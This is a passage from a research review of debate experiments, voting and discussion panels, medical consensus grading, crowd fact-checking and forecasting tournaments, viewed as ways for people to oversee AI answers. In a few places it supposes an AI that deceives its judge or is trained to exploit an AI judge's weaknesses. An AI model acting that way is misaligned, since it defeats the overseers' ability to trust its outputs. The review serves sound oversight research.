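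Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 33% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning. Michael and colleagues think more training could prevent such errors. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, and a better judge could do less to prevent those.

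When GPT-4 played the debaters and the consultant, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy. Practised judges are therefore not enough if the debaters argue badly. The study also had no group of inexperienced judges, so we can't tell how much practice contributed to the 84%. The researchers added consultancy about four months after the debates began, and judges may have improved by then. This would have favoured consultancy, so it can't explain debate's lead.

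Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a clear result with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and the system used the one a second AI rated most persuasive. The researchers recruited 30 human judges through Pareto, a referral-based worker platform, then trained them and kept 21 after a test.

They selected judges without using the correct answers, based on how often the judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. Developers could do the same for questions with no answer key. But selecting for agreement could favour people who make the same mistakes, and assessing their explanations only partly guards against this.

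The human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. People who had read the full story scored 89% in earlier tests, but they would probably do better on the questions Khan and colleagues selected, because every untimed reader had answered those correctly. Debate therefore closed between 70% (if readers would score 100%) and 97% (if they would score 89%) of the gap between judges who saw only the question and answers and people who had read the story.

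The AI judges of the time scored 76% with debate and 54% with consultancy, well below human judges. Their accuracy rose when the debaters were more persuasive but fell when the consultant was more persuasive. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer debate, since training an AI for a judge's approval makes it more persuasive.

### Judges with mistaken beliefs

A judge who has no knowledge of a subject may still have strong opinions about it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested how such opinions affect judges. It used 121 claims about COVID-19 whose verdicts were based on published research, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer droplets than surgical masks.

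The study selected 68 judges from 650 people surveyed on Prolific at about $16 an hour. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, where they could ask questions, and answered again at the end. The AIs could cite both reliable and unreliable sources, but the judges could not consult the research themselves. A session took about 11 minutes, and the study analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

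| Judges | Before and after consultancy | Before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 63.4%, 56.0% | 64.2%, 71.1% |
| Sceptical views | 59.3%, 64.3% | 62.0%, 69.0% |
| All | 61.4%, 60.0% | 63.2%, 70.1% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. It also improved calibration as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

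The sceptics started only two to four points behind the mainstream group, so someone's general view of the pandemic poorly predicted how well they judged particular claims. The sceptics were harder to mislead. The published session counts imply that when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, sceptics finished with the right one 47% of the time, compared with 29% for the mainstream group. When the consultant argued for the right answer, the figures were 82% and 86%. The sceptics might distrust advisers in general, which would be useful in a judge whose adviser is as likely to be wrong as right. But the overall difference between the groups in consultancy was not statistically significant.

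Practice and selection may explain part of debate's ten-point lead over consultancy. Everyone did consultancy first, and only 51 of the 68 judges went on to debate. The researchers chose those 51 for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning, much as one would choose adjudicators. Before the debates, they were hardly more accurate than the full group had been before consultancy, so they didn't simply know more about COVID-19, but they could have been better at using what the AIs told them.

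### AI judges that scored higher than people

Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with GPT-4o. They gave some of these AI judges a persona copied from a human participant, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. With debate, the judges with personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 70.7%.

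The debaters knew the AI judge's persona in the 78.5% condition and could adapt their arguments to it. When they didn't know the persona, the AI judges scored 77.3%. That score is the fairer one to compare with the human judges' score, because the debaters knew nothing about the human judges either.

It's unclear why a persona would help, since it adds no facts about the claims. In the consultancy version, the prompt with a persona, unlike the plain prompt, also told the AI judge to count evidence as verified only if it came with a source. If the debate prompts differed in the same way, that instruction may explain some of the gain. GPT-4o may also have learned from its training data which claims were true, whereas the human judges had to rely on memory and the debate.

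In the later study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker AI judges mostly gained nothing. The commercial AI judges without planted beliefs were more accurate than people both before debate (85% to 93%) and after it (79% to 96%). People gained more than these judges because they started so much lower. If the aim is to have the more accurate judge on factual questions like these, both studies support using AI.

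People and AI judges make some different mistakes, which is a better reason to keep people involved. The AI judges with personas agreed with the human verdict in 66.1% of debates. With the accuracies given above, two judges whose mistakes were unrelated would agree about 61% of the time. If the agreement rate covers the same debates as the accuracy figures, the person was right and the AI judge wrong in roughly 13% of all debates. Some of those correct human verdicts were lucky guesses, and a developer would need a way to tell in advance which cases to send to a person. But an AI trained to convince GPT-4o would probably learn GPT-4o's weaknesses first, and people who don't share those weaknesses could reveal this. That is a reason to have people check a sample of verdicts, even if AI judges decide most debates.

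### Judges, task or hidden information

| Study | Judges | Access to the source | With debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Screened crowdworkers | 90 seconds | 71.7% | 73.3%, quotations only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Selected freelancers | Up to 5 minutes | 72.2% | 74.8%, quotations only |
| Michael and colleagues | Practised debaters | Quotations only | 84% | 74%, consultancy |
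| Khan and colleagues | Trained and selected workers | Quotations only | 88% | 78%, consultancy |
| Rahman and colleagues | Lay people with known beliefs | Debaters' citations only | 70.1% | 60.0%, consultancy |

The four reading experiments used questions from the same collection, so the subject can't explain why two failed and two succeeded. Judges' access to the story fits the results better, since debate improved accuracy only when they could not open it. Much of debate's value may have come from debaters finding the relevant passages. Debate did not help the stronger judges in the second Parrish experiment, who could read the story. But the successful experiments also used longer exchanges and more experienced judges, and nobody varied these features separately. The successful experiments also compared debate with consultancy, while the Parrish experiments compared it with quotations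 alone.

Debaters can know more than the judge even when no document is hidden. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no special access to the answers, yet people still benefited, presumably because the AI knew more about the topics than they did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on programming and logic problems, and the judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. One AI defended its own answer, and a critic could agree or disagree. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models.

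In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds for people, a useful test for adjudicators would record how often they check a debater's claims as well as how often they reach the right verdict.

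Consultancy is also an unusually weak opponent. Elasky and colleagues point out that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look worse than it would be in use. The COVID-19 experiment allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. All judges together were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If *c* is the share of claims on which the consultant is right, then

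accuracy with consultancy = 0.84c + 0.37(1 − c)

At c = 0.5 this gives the reported 60%. At c = 0.7 it gives 70%, the same as debate, and at c = 0.9 about 79%. If judges behaved the same way, a single adviser who was usually right would produce better verdicts than a debate. Debate is more valuable when the AI is often wrong, or when it may try to deceive the judge and nobody knows how often it does.

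### Experts and lay people judging the same debates

None of these experiments gave the same debates to domain experts and lay judges. The "expert" judge in Khan and colleagues' study is an AI that can read the story, and the reading questions have no professional experts. The experiments therefore can't show whether debate makes a cardiologist's knowledge unnecessary, and the case for the trained adjudicator depends on that claim.

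An expert would start with more correct answers but might also be more confident in the wrong ones. In the COVID-19 debates, judges who began with the wrong answer and low confidence switched to the right one 61.5% of the time. Among those with strong confidence, only 33.3% did. Strongly confident judges who began with the right answer abandoned it 13.1% of the time. If these last two rates applied to an expert who was right 80% of the time before the debate, the debate would reduce the expert's accuracy to about 76%:

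0.8 × (1 − 0.131) + 0.2 × 0.333 ≈ 0.76

The rates come from lay people, and an expert with good reasons for a correct answer should be harder to talk out of it. But the calculation shows why we can't assume that debate helps experts just because it helps novices.

A direct test could use questions with firm answers that specialists find difficult but can often answer. Researchers would randomly assign cardiologists, crowdworkers and trained adjudicators to judge the questions with or without a debate transcript. If debate does what its supporters hope, the gap between the cardiologists and the other two groups should be much smaller with the transcript. Detecting a difference between 70% accuracy in one group and 80% in another, by the usual statistical standards, would require about 290 independent judgements from each. Some of the debates should include long arguments whose flaws are hard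 to find, because cardiologists would have the greatest advantage on these, according to Barnes and Christiano's account.

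## Panels and adjudicators compared by vote, discussion and final ruling

Most debate experiments give each debate to a single judge. In a study accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2026, Carro and colleagues also looked at groups, which allows a first comparison of voting with discussion. They recruited 507 lay people through Prolific, and each took part only once.

### Judges who begin with the wrong idea

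The questions covered ten scientific and technical topics that few lay people know well, such as mirror molecules, nuclear fusion and exascale computing. Participants first chose between a true and a false general claim about the topic, then answered a narrower question. The researchers kept the groups choosing each claim roughly equal in size. People with the same misconception tended to make the same mistake on the narrower question. For example, someone who believed that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft would probably also believe that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The correct answer was that it had banned such flights.

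After answering, some participants read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, each of which made three arguments of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single consultant. Everyone then answered again.

| Condition | People | Accuracy before and after | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3%, 48.8% | 57%, 73% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3%, 57.6% | 58%, 68% |
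| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6%, 58.4% | 53%, 57% |

In the second row, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate. The result in the third row may mean that people learned something general from the debate, but it could also be due to chance.

An accuracy of 57.6% is modest when guessing gives 50%. Debate raised accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who began with the false general claim, but most of them still got the question wrong.

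Carro and colleagues took the true statements from sources such as NASA and wrote false ones of similar length and detail. No subject expert checked the statements. One of their "true" general claims is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. A specialist might dispute this, depending on what counts as an organ, but a well-informed judge who rejected it would be scored as wrong.

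### Votes that nobody cast

Carro and colleagues simulated majority votes by sorting 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then working out what each group's majority would have chosen. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for people in the study. After the debate, weighted voting was right in only two more groups than unweighted voting, which could easily be luck, and the 65.3% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

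Voting also exaggerates the effect of debate, as Condorcet's theorem predicts when individual accuracy rises from below one half to above it. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, individuals were right 48.5% of the time before the debate and 58.6% after it. Three independent voters with 58.6% accuracy would produce a correct majority 62.8% of the time, almost exactly what Carro and colleagues report. So voting added about four percentage points to a typical individual's accuracy after a debate.

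The members' starting beliefs made far more difference. After the debate, the majority was right in 83.3% of groups where most members had initially believed the true general claim, and in 41.7% of groups where most had initially believed the false one. Weighting by confidence raised the second figure only to 44.4%. If a misconception is common in the population, most randomly chosen panels will start with a majority who believe it.

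Confidence helped identify which individual verdicts to trust. Among people who read a debate, accuracy was 61.3% overall but 74.0% among those at least 75% confident. A developer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else. This would be unwise after consultancy, where confidence rose but accuracy did not.

### Discussion after the debate

Another 127 people read a debate, answered, and then joined a small chat room with others who had read it. A coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute and closed the discussion after three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Only 13 people changed their answer, six for the better and seven for the worse. Average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

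Another 105 people had their discussion with two AI models, each arguing for one of the answers. These people did not know who the other speakers were. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a net gain of three people, which could easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues describe voting as the best of their group methods, but the evidence that it beats discussion is weak. People in the human chat rooms were already right 63.0% of the time before they talked, slightly more often than the majority votes were. The researchers also scored individual answers after discussion but group decisions for voting. A fair test would compare a room's vote before discussion with the same room's vote afterwards. As happened in the chat rooms, a few minutes of talk can make judges more confident without making them more accurate, which would be bad for a panel that approves an AI's actions.

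Panels of AI judges were cheap enough for the researchers to study how members influence one another. They instructed each judge to hold a true or false belief about the topic. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered members changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for majority members. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these rates were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

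In panels of seven copies of the same model, outnumbered judges gave up correct answers more often (16.5%) than wrong ones (8.6%). In panels of seven that mixed models and personas, they gave up correct answers less often (11.1%) than wrong ones (27.8%), and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. It's unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas helped, and Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in the mixed panels. Increasing a panel from three members to seven made no reliable difference with any method. People may not conform in the same way as language models with planted beliefs, but it would still be prudent for a human panel to record each member's verdict before discussion and not to require unanimity.

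### Why discussion worked in an auditorium

A much larger experiment had found that discussion helps. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires for eight numerical estimates, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, with 20 seconds per question, then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, they answered all eight alone again.

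The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers. Answers to questions that people had not discussed improved by less than 3%, so a second chance to think does not explain the difference. In a follow-up with 100 students, the average of four groups was again more accurate than the average of the whole auditorium. The students reported that they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together. The auditorium groups did better than they would have by taking the median or following their most confident member.

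Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast with Carro and colleagues. In the auditorium, discussion brought the members of each group closer together but moved the groups further apart, so their errors partly cancelled when Navajas and colleagues averaged across groups. The answer from one group, or the average from two, was no better than the average of the same people's first answers. Carro and colleagues never combined verdicts from different rooms, so they could not have seen the benefit of averaging across groups.

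The type of question also matters. A group that discusses a number can discard an absurd guess or settle on a figure that nobody had proposed. When there are only two options, discussion can only move people from one to the other. The members of an auditorium group probably also knew different things, perhaps how many floors the tower has or how tall a nearby building is. Carro and colleagues' judges had all just read the same debate on a subject they knew little about, so they had few new facts to offer each other. The auditorium groups also hadn't faced anyone trying to mislead them before their discussion.

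This suggests dividing a twelve-person overseer panel into four separate groups and combining the groups' answers, instead of having all twelve work together. The auditorium result supports this for estimates such as a dose or a probability, but neither experiment tested it for a choice between two answers.

### Specialists who discuss until they agree

Medical researchers often need a reference answer for images that experts read differently. They can take a majority vote, ask a senior colleague to settle disputes, or have the experts discuss each case until they agree. The last two are forms of adjudication. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared voting with discussion for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 photographs of the back of the eye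 on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe form. They then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

Individual specialists had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases which that consensus graded as moderate or worse disease, and a majority vote caught 88.1%. The remaining 11.9% emerged only in discussion, because at most one specialist had initially graded the disease as moderate or worse, and a vote would have overruled that person. In discussion, a specialist could show the others a tiny bulge in a blood vessel or explain that an apparent bulge was dust on the lens. The judges in the chat rooms had no comparable evidence to show.

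This comparison favours discussion by design, because Krause and colleagues used the outcome of the discussion as the correct answer. If a persuasive specialist had talked the other two into a mistake, the mistake would have counted as correct. The specialists also discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed, so anything that all three missed still counts as healthy. Carro and colleagues had answers that did not depend on their judges, so they could see that discussion had added nothing.

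Some indirect evidence suggests that the specialists' consensus was better than their vote. Krause and colleagues trained an AI system to detect the disease and tested whether sharper images helped. They measured how reliably it ranked a diseased eye above a healthy one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For mild or worse disease, sharper images raised this score from 0.952 to 0.984 when the system was graded against the consensus, but by no more than about 0.01 when it was graded against the majority vote. The vote apparently contained enough errors to obscure a real improvement.

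The project also shows how to ration expert time. Krause and colleagues trained the system on more than 1.6 million images labeled by ordinary graders and eye doctors. They used the specialists' consensus on 3,737 images to choose between versions. The finished system was about as accurate as an individual specialist.

General ophthalmologists also did better as a panel. Three of them scored between 0.80 and 0.84 individually, and 0.87 by majority vote, on a measure of agreement with the specialists' consensus where 1 is perfect. The individual specialists scored between 0.82 and 0.91. Three general ophthalmologists voting together could therefore substitute for one specialist on this task, even though the specialists had set the reference answer.

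### Crowds against professional fact-checkers

Fact-checking offers the most direct comparison between lay crowds and professionals. A professional fact-checker is a kind of trained adjudicator, since the same person may check claims on subjects as different as vaccines and tax.

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged as possibly needing a check. Three professionals spent up to half an hour researching each article. On Mechanical Turk, 1,128 Americans rated articles for accuracy after seeing only the headline and opening sentence, taking about 36 seconds per article. The researchers then simulated crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

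The three professionals' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When raters could see who had published the article, a crowd of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average rating, which was not significantly lower. A crowd of 22 reached 0.66, which was significantly higher. Ten ratings cost about 90 cents per article.

The two correlations are not quite comparable, however. Averaging three professionals removes some of their individual quirks, so the average is easier to match than any one of them. If all three used the rating scale to a similar extent, the crowd's correlation with a single professional would be about

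0.58 × √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.50

for a crowd of eight, and about 0.57 for a crowd of 22. Both are below the 0.62 between two professionals. By this stricter standard the crowd came close to a professional without matching one, which is still impressive for people who had seen only a headline.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They took popular new articles from low-quality news sites and had crowds and professionals judge them within 72 hours of publication. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) reports the main figures from this study, which collected 12,883 lay judgements of 135 articles. An individual professional agreed with the most common verdict of the other professionals 72.8% of the time. Crowds that simply voted stayed below 63%, or reached 64% if every member had high political knowledge. The best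 machine-learning method for combining lay answers scored 68%, against 69.4% for professionals on the same articles.

Sanderson and Tucker point to three differences that might explain why the studies disagree. Many of Allen and colleagues' articles were months or years old, so the truth was well established before anyone rated them. Some came from mainstream outlets, which lay people seem to judge more accurately. And Allen and colleagues' raters saw only the headline and opening, while Godel and colleagues' raters received the full article. Superhuman oversight is more like judging new claims from unreliable sources, because nobody has yet published the answer and the author may be trying to deceive, which suggests that the less favourable result is the better guide.

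### Looking for evidence separately

In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) had three groups of crowdworkers rate how misleading articles from both collections were. The first group only opened each article before rating it. The second also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. The third reviewed links from the second group instead of searching. The team scored lay panels and panels of journalists by how well they predicted the ratings of one further journalist.

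| What lay raters did | Raters needed to match one journalist | Two journalists | Three journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the article | 8 | More than 54 | More than 54 |
| Searched for evidence themselves | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Reviewed links that others had found | 4 | 14 | More than 54 |

Crowds whose members searched could match three journalists, while crowds that didn't search couldn't match two at any size tested. At $1 per rating, four people who searched cost $4 per article. Some of the improvement may come from selection, because the search task deterred more people. About 2,200 people had to start it to produce 622 qualified raters, compared with about 1,500 for the simplest task.

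The last row is relevant to how a panel should be given AI assistance. Individuals who reviewed shared links predicted a journalist's rating as well as those who had searched for themselves, and the liberals and conservatives among them agreed with each other more. But large groups of them did worse than large groups of searchers, and Resnick and colleagues suspect that the shared links led them to make the same errors. Giving a whole panel a single AI summary could have the same effect, which members might avoid by searching separately or reading different summaries.

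Agreement with journalists is also an imperfect measure of truth. Among people who searched, three liberals or six conservatives were enough to match one journalist. Liberals may have been better informed, or the journalists may have shared their bias. Resnick and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data.

Social media companies have since put crowd fact-checking into practice. In early 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its professional fact-checking programme with Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections and other users rate them. The crowd still relies partly on professionals. About a third of notes cite a professional fact-checking source, according to research summarised in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) therefore describes such systems as hybrids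 of crowd and professional work. *Community moderation and the new epistemology of fact checking on social media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) concludes that community efforts can't replace professionals. Some of the crowd's accuracy comes from looking up experts' work, which won't be possible for questions beyond human knowledge.

Crowds may also find scientific claims harder to judge than political ones. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Bhuiyan and colleagues in which crowd ratings of credibility matched those of journalism experts more closely than those of science experts. Results from news articles may therefore overstate how well crowdworkers would judge the heart patient's dose.

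### What training and written standards add

Some of fact-checkers' advantage comes from a habit that other people can learn. Resnick and colleagues describe work by Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who found that journalists judging an article look for what other sources say about the claim and its author. College students and even history professors mostly examined the article itself, and judged worse as a result. The professors' academic expertise did not include this skill, an example of the gap between expertise and judging ability that Irving and Askell suspected. After two 75-minute lessons, students searched and reasoned more like the journalists. In Resnick and colleagues' study, requiring crowdworkers to search improved their judgements even without lessons.

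Selecting people for ability had a smaller effect. In Allen and colleagues' study, people who knew more about politics, or who tended to reflect more before answering, agreed more with the professionals. Limiting a crowd of 26 to the higher-scoring half on either measure did not significantly improve its agreement with the professionals, since a crowd of that size already averages out most individual mistakes. But it roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the agreement between professionals, so selection is mainly useful for small panels.

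Written standards help when people disagree about what the categories mean. Some of Krause and colleagues' specialists had been counting fatty deposits in the eye as a warning sign if they lay within two disc diameters of a certain point, while the limit in the standard protocol was one. (A disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye.) Resolving this didn't require better eyesight or more medical knowledge. The specialists also found that the official definitions were unclear about cases between grades, and many disputes disappeared once they agreed on more precise ones. They said they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice.

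A standard cannot remove disagreement about what people see or about borderline cases. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images* (2026), a surgeon, a trainee surgeon and a medical graduate student judged from photographs whether patients were ready for a bowel examination. They followed a written guideline that broke the judgement into colour, cloudiness and residue, but all three agreed on only 47.2% of 1,018 images. The researchers settled nearly all the others by majority vote.

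Finer scales also leave more room for disagreement. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact on statements by Donald Trump. The two agreed almost completely on the basic verdict but only moderately on how deceptive a statement was. An approver who only accepts or rejects actions may therefore need less training than a rater who scores answers from one to seven.

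### When a final ruling conceals disagreement

A final ruling produces one answer per case, whether or not the panel members agreed. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, published in 2025, eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience separately diagnosed 792 skin lesions. They were unanimous on 53.5%, and at least five agreed on another 37.4%. For the remaining 9.1%, no diagnosis had a majority, so the most experienced pathologist decided. An AI system scored against these final diagnoses could be marked wrong even if it agreed with four of the pathologists, because the most experienced one disagreed.

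Seniority also doesn't guarantee better information. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of gum disease, two dentists who had seen the full records and X-rays could not agree on seven cases. A more experienced colleague made the binding decision from written summaries alone, because data-protection rules barred access to the rest. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, but the final answers alone don't show which seven cases it affected.

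Some researchers leave out disputed cases. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, also from 2026, tested each reader only on images where the other two agreed. This avoids arbitrary rulings but removes many of the hardest images, so the measured accuracy may be higher than readers would achieve in a clinic.

Even unanimous readers can be wrong if the image doesn't show the disease. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a 2026 review of 44 studies of AI for dental X-rays, found that in 34 of them the reference answer was a reading of the same X-ray the AI was given, or its origin could not be determined. Adding more readers would not help with an infection that doesn't show on the X-ray, but a different kind of scan might.

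A final ruling hides little disagreement when the task is easy. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, three specialists agreed completely on 97.5% of cases before any discussion, though 91% of the images they agreed on showed no lesion. Developers can tell whether a task is this easy only by collecting separate verdicts first, and developers of medical AI often don't report enough for readers to judge. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) covers 167 sets of eye images used to test such systems. Of these sets, 17% had only one grader, and for about a third the developers did not report the number of graders.

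The reason for a disagreement determines whether a ruling is appropriate. If one person missed a lesion or used the wrong definition, discussion can correct the mistake, and the final answer is better than the original votes. But when Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers compared notes during their trial round, they found that their disputes were "real, reasoned disagreements" and not the result of carelessness. All three went on to give the same verdict on only 49.3% of the articles, and each gave a different verdict on 8.7%. A platform that has to decide whether to label such an article still needs a single answer, but a developer who uses the articles to train or test an AI system can keep all three verdicts and the reasons for them.

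## Forecasting tournaments with experts, selected amateurs and combined crowds

Forecasting tournaments are the closest thing to a test of Irving and Askell's idea of "superjudges". They have compared specialists, amateurs and groups on hundreds of questions about public events, and followed some of the same people for years. Even experts don't know the answers beforehand, but the events later reveal them, so the organisers don't need a panel's opinion as the reference answer. If someone gives a 70% chance that a president will leave office by the end of the year, everyone will know in January whether it happened. When professional fact-checkers disagree about an article, by contrast, further evidence may never show who was right.

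### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which Rahman and colleagues also used in their COVID-19 debates. In its original form it covers every possible outcome:

Brier score = Σ (f − o)², summed over the possible outcomes

Here *f* is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome, and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.5 either way, and the worst possible score is 2. Rahman and colleagues counted only one of the two squares, which halves the scores.

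The rule rewards honest forecasts. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect to score 0.42 by saying 70%, 0.50 by saying 90% and 0.60 by saying 100%.

Statisticians split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Calibration error is small if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Variability depends only on the questions. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

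### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost twenty years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he analysed more than 82,000 predictions by 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism, on subjects inside and outside their fields. A typical question had three answers, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Participants divided ten points among the answers, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*.

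In the interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says the book's main finding is that "political experts are pretty seriously overconfident". People often summarise the book as showing that experts are terrible forecasters, but in the review *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins concludes from it that experts did badly, other people did worse, and simple algorithms did better than either.

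Forecasters' style of thinking also mattered. Tetlock called people who see events through one specialised framework hedgehogs, and people who draw on several perspectives foxes. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* reports that foxes tend to do better in forecasting competitions. A cardiologist could be either, so a developer can't tell from a degree which kind they are hiring.

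### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, paid five university groups to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

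The project began with 2,246 volunteers, who were amateurs at forecasting but not typical crowdworkers. Each needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests, and 64% had some postgraduate training. The project paid them $150 for the first year and $250 for the second if they forecast enough questions, regardless of accuracy.

Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to receive either about 45 minutes of training or none. The probability training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. At the end of the first year, the researchers took the five most accurate people from each of twelve experimental conditions, about 2% of all volunteers, and put these 60 "superforecasters" into five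 teams of their own.

The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

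In the middle two weeks, training reduced the error scores of people working alone by about 8%, and teamwork reduced those of untrained people by about 18%. Superforecasters' error scores were 32% lower than those of ordinary trained teams. Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last week.

Some of the top scorers on a first test will just have been lucky. Suppose 2,000 people each answer 50 questions, with a 60% chance of getting any one right. The best 2% will average about 77% by luck alone, then fall back to about 60% on the next test. The superforecasters did not fall back, and *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports the same result for a second year running. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) also describes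 growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait and that people with good records tend to keep them.

Talent was probably not the only reason the superforecasters did well. They worked with other top performers and updated their forecasts far more often, averaging 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. A developer who hired the same 60 people to judge answers alone, with three minutes for each answer, might get much less from them.

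Forecasters with good records can also be surprised. One question asked whether government forces would be in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than untrained individuals, who scored 1.31. So a single dramatic success or failure is weak evidence of an overseer's skill.

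Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which covers 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts, that people who were more intelligent, politically knowledgeable and open-minded tended to forecast more accurately. AI Impacts notes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that intelligence was not the dominant factor. This favours selecting overseers by a trial on real questions rather than by an intelligence test.

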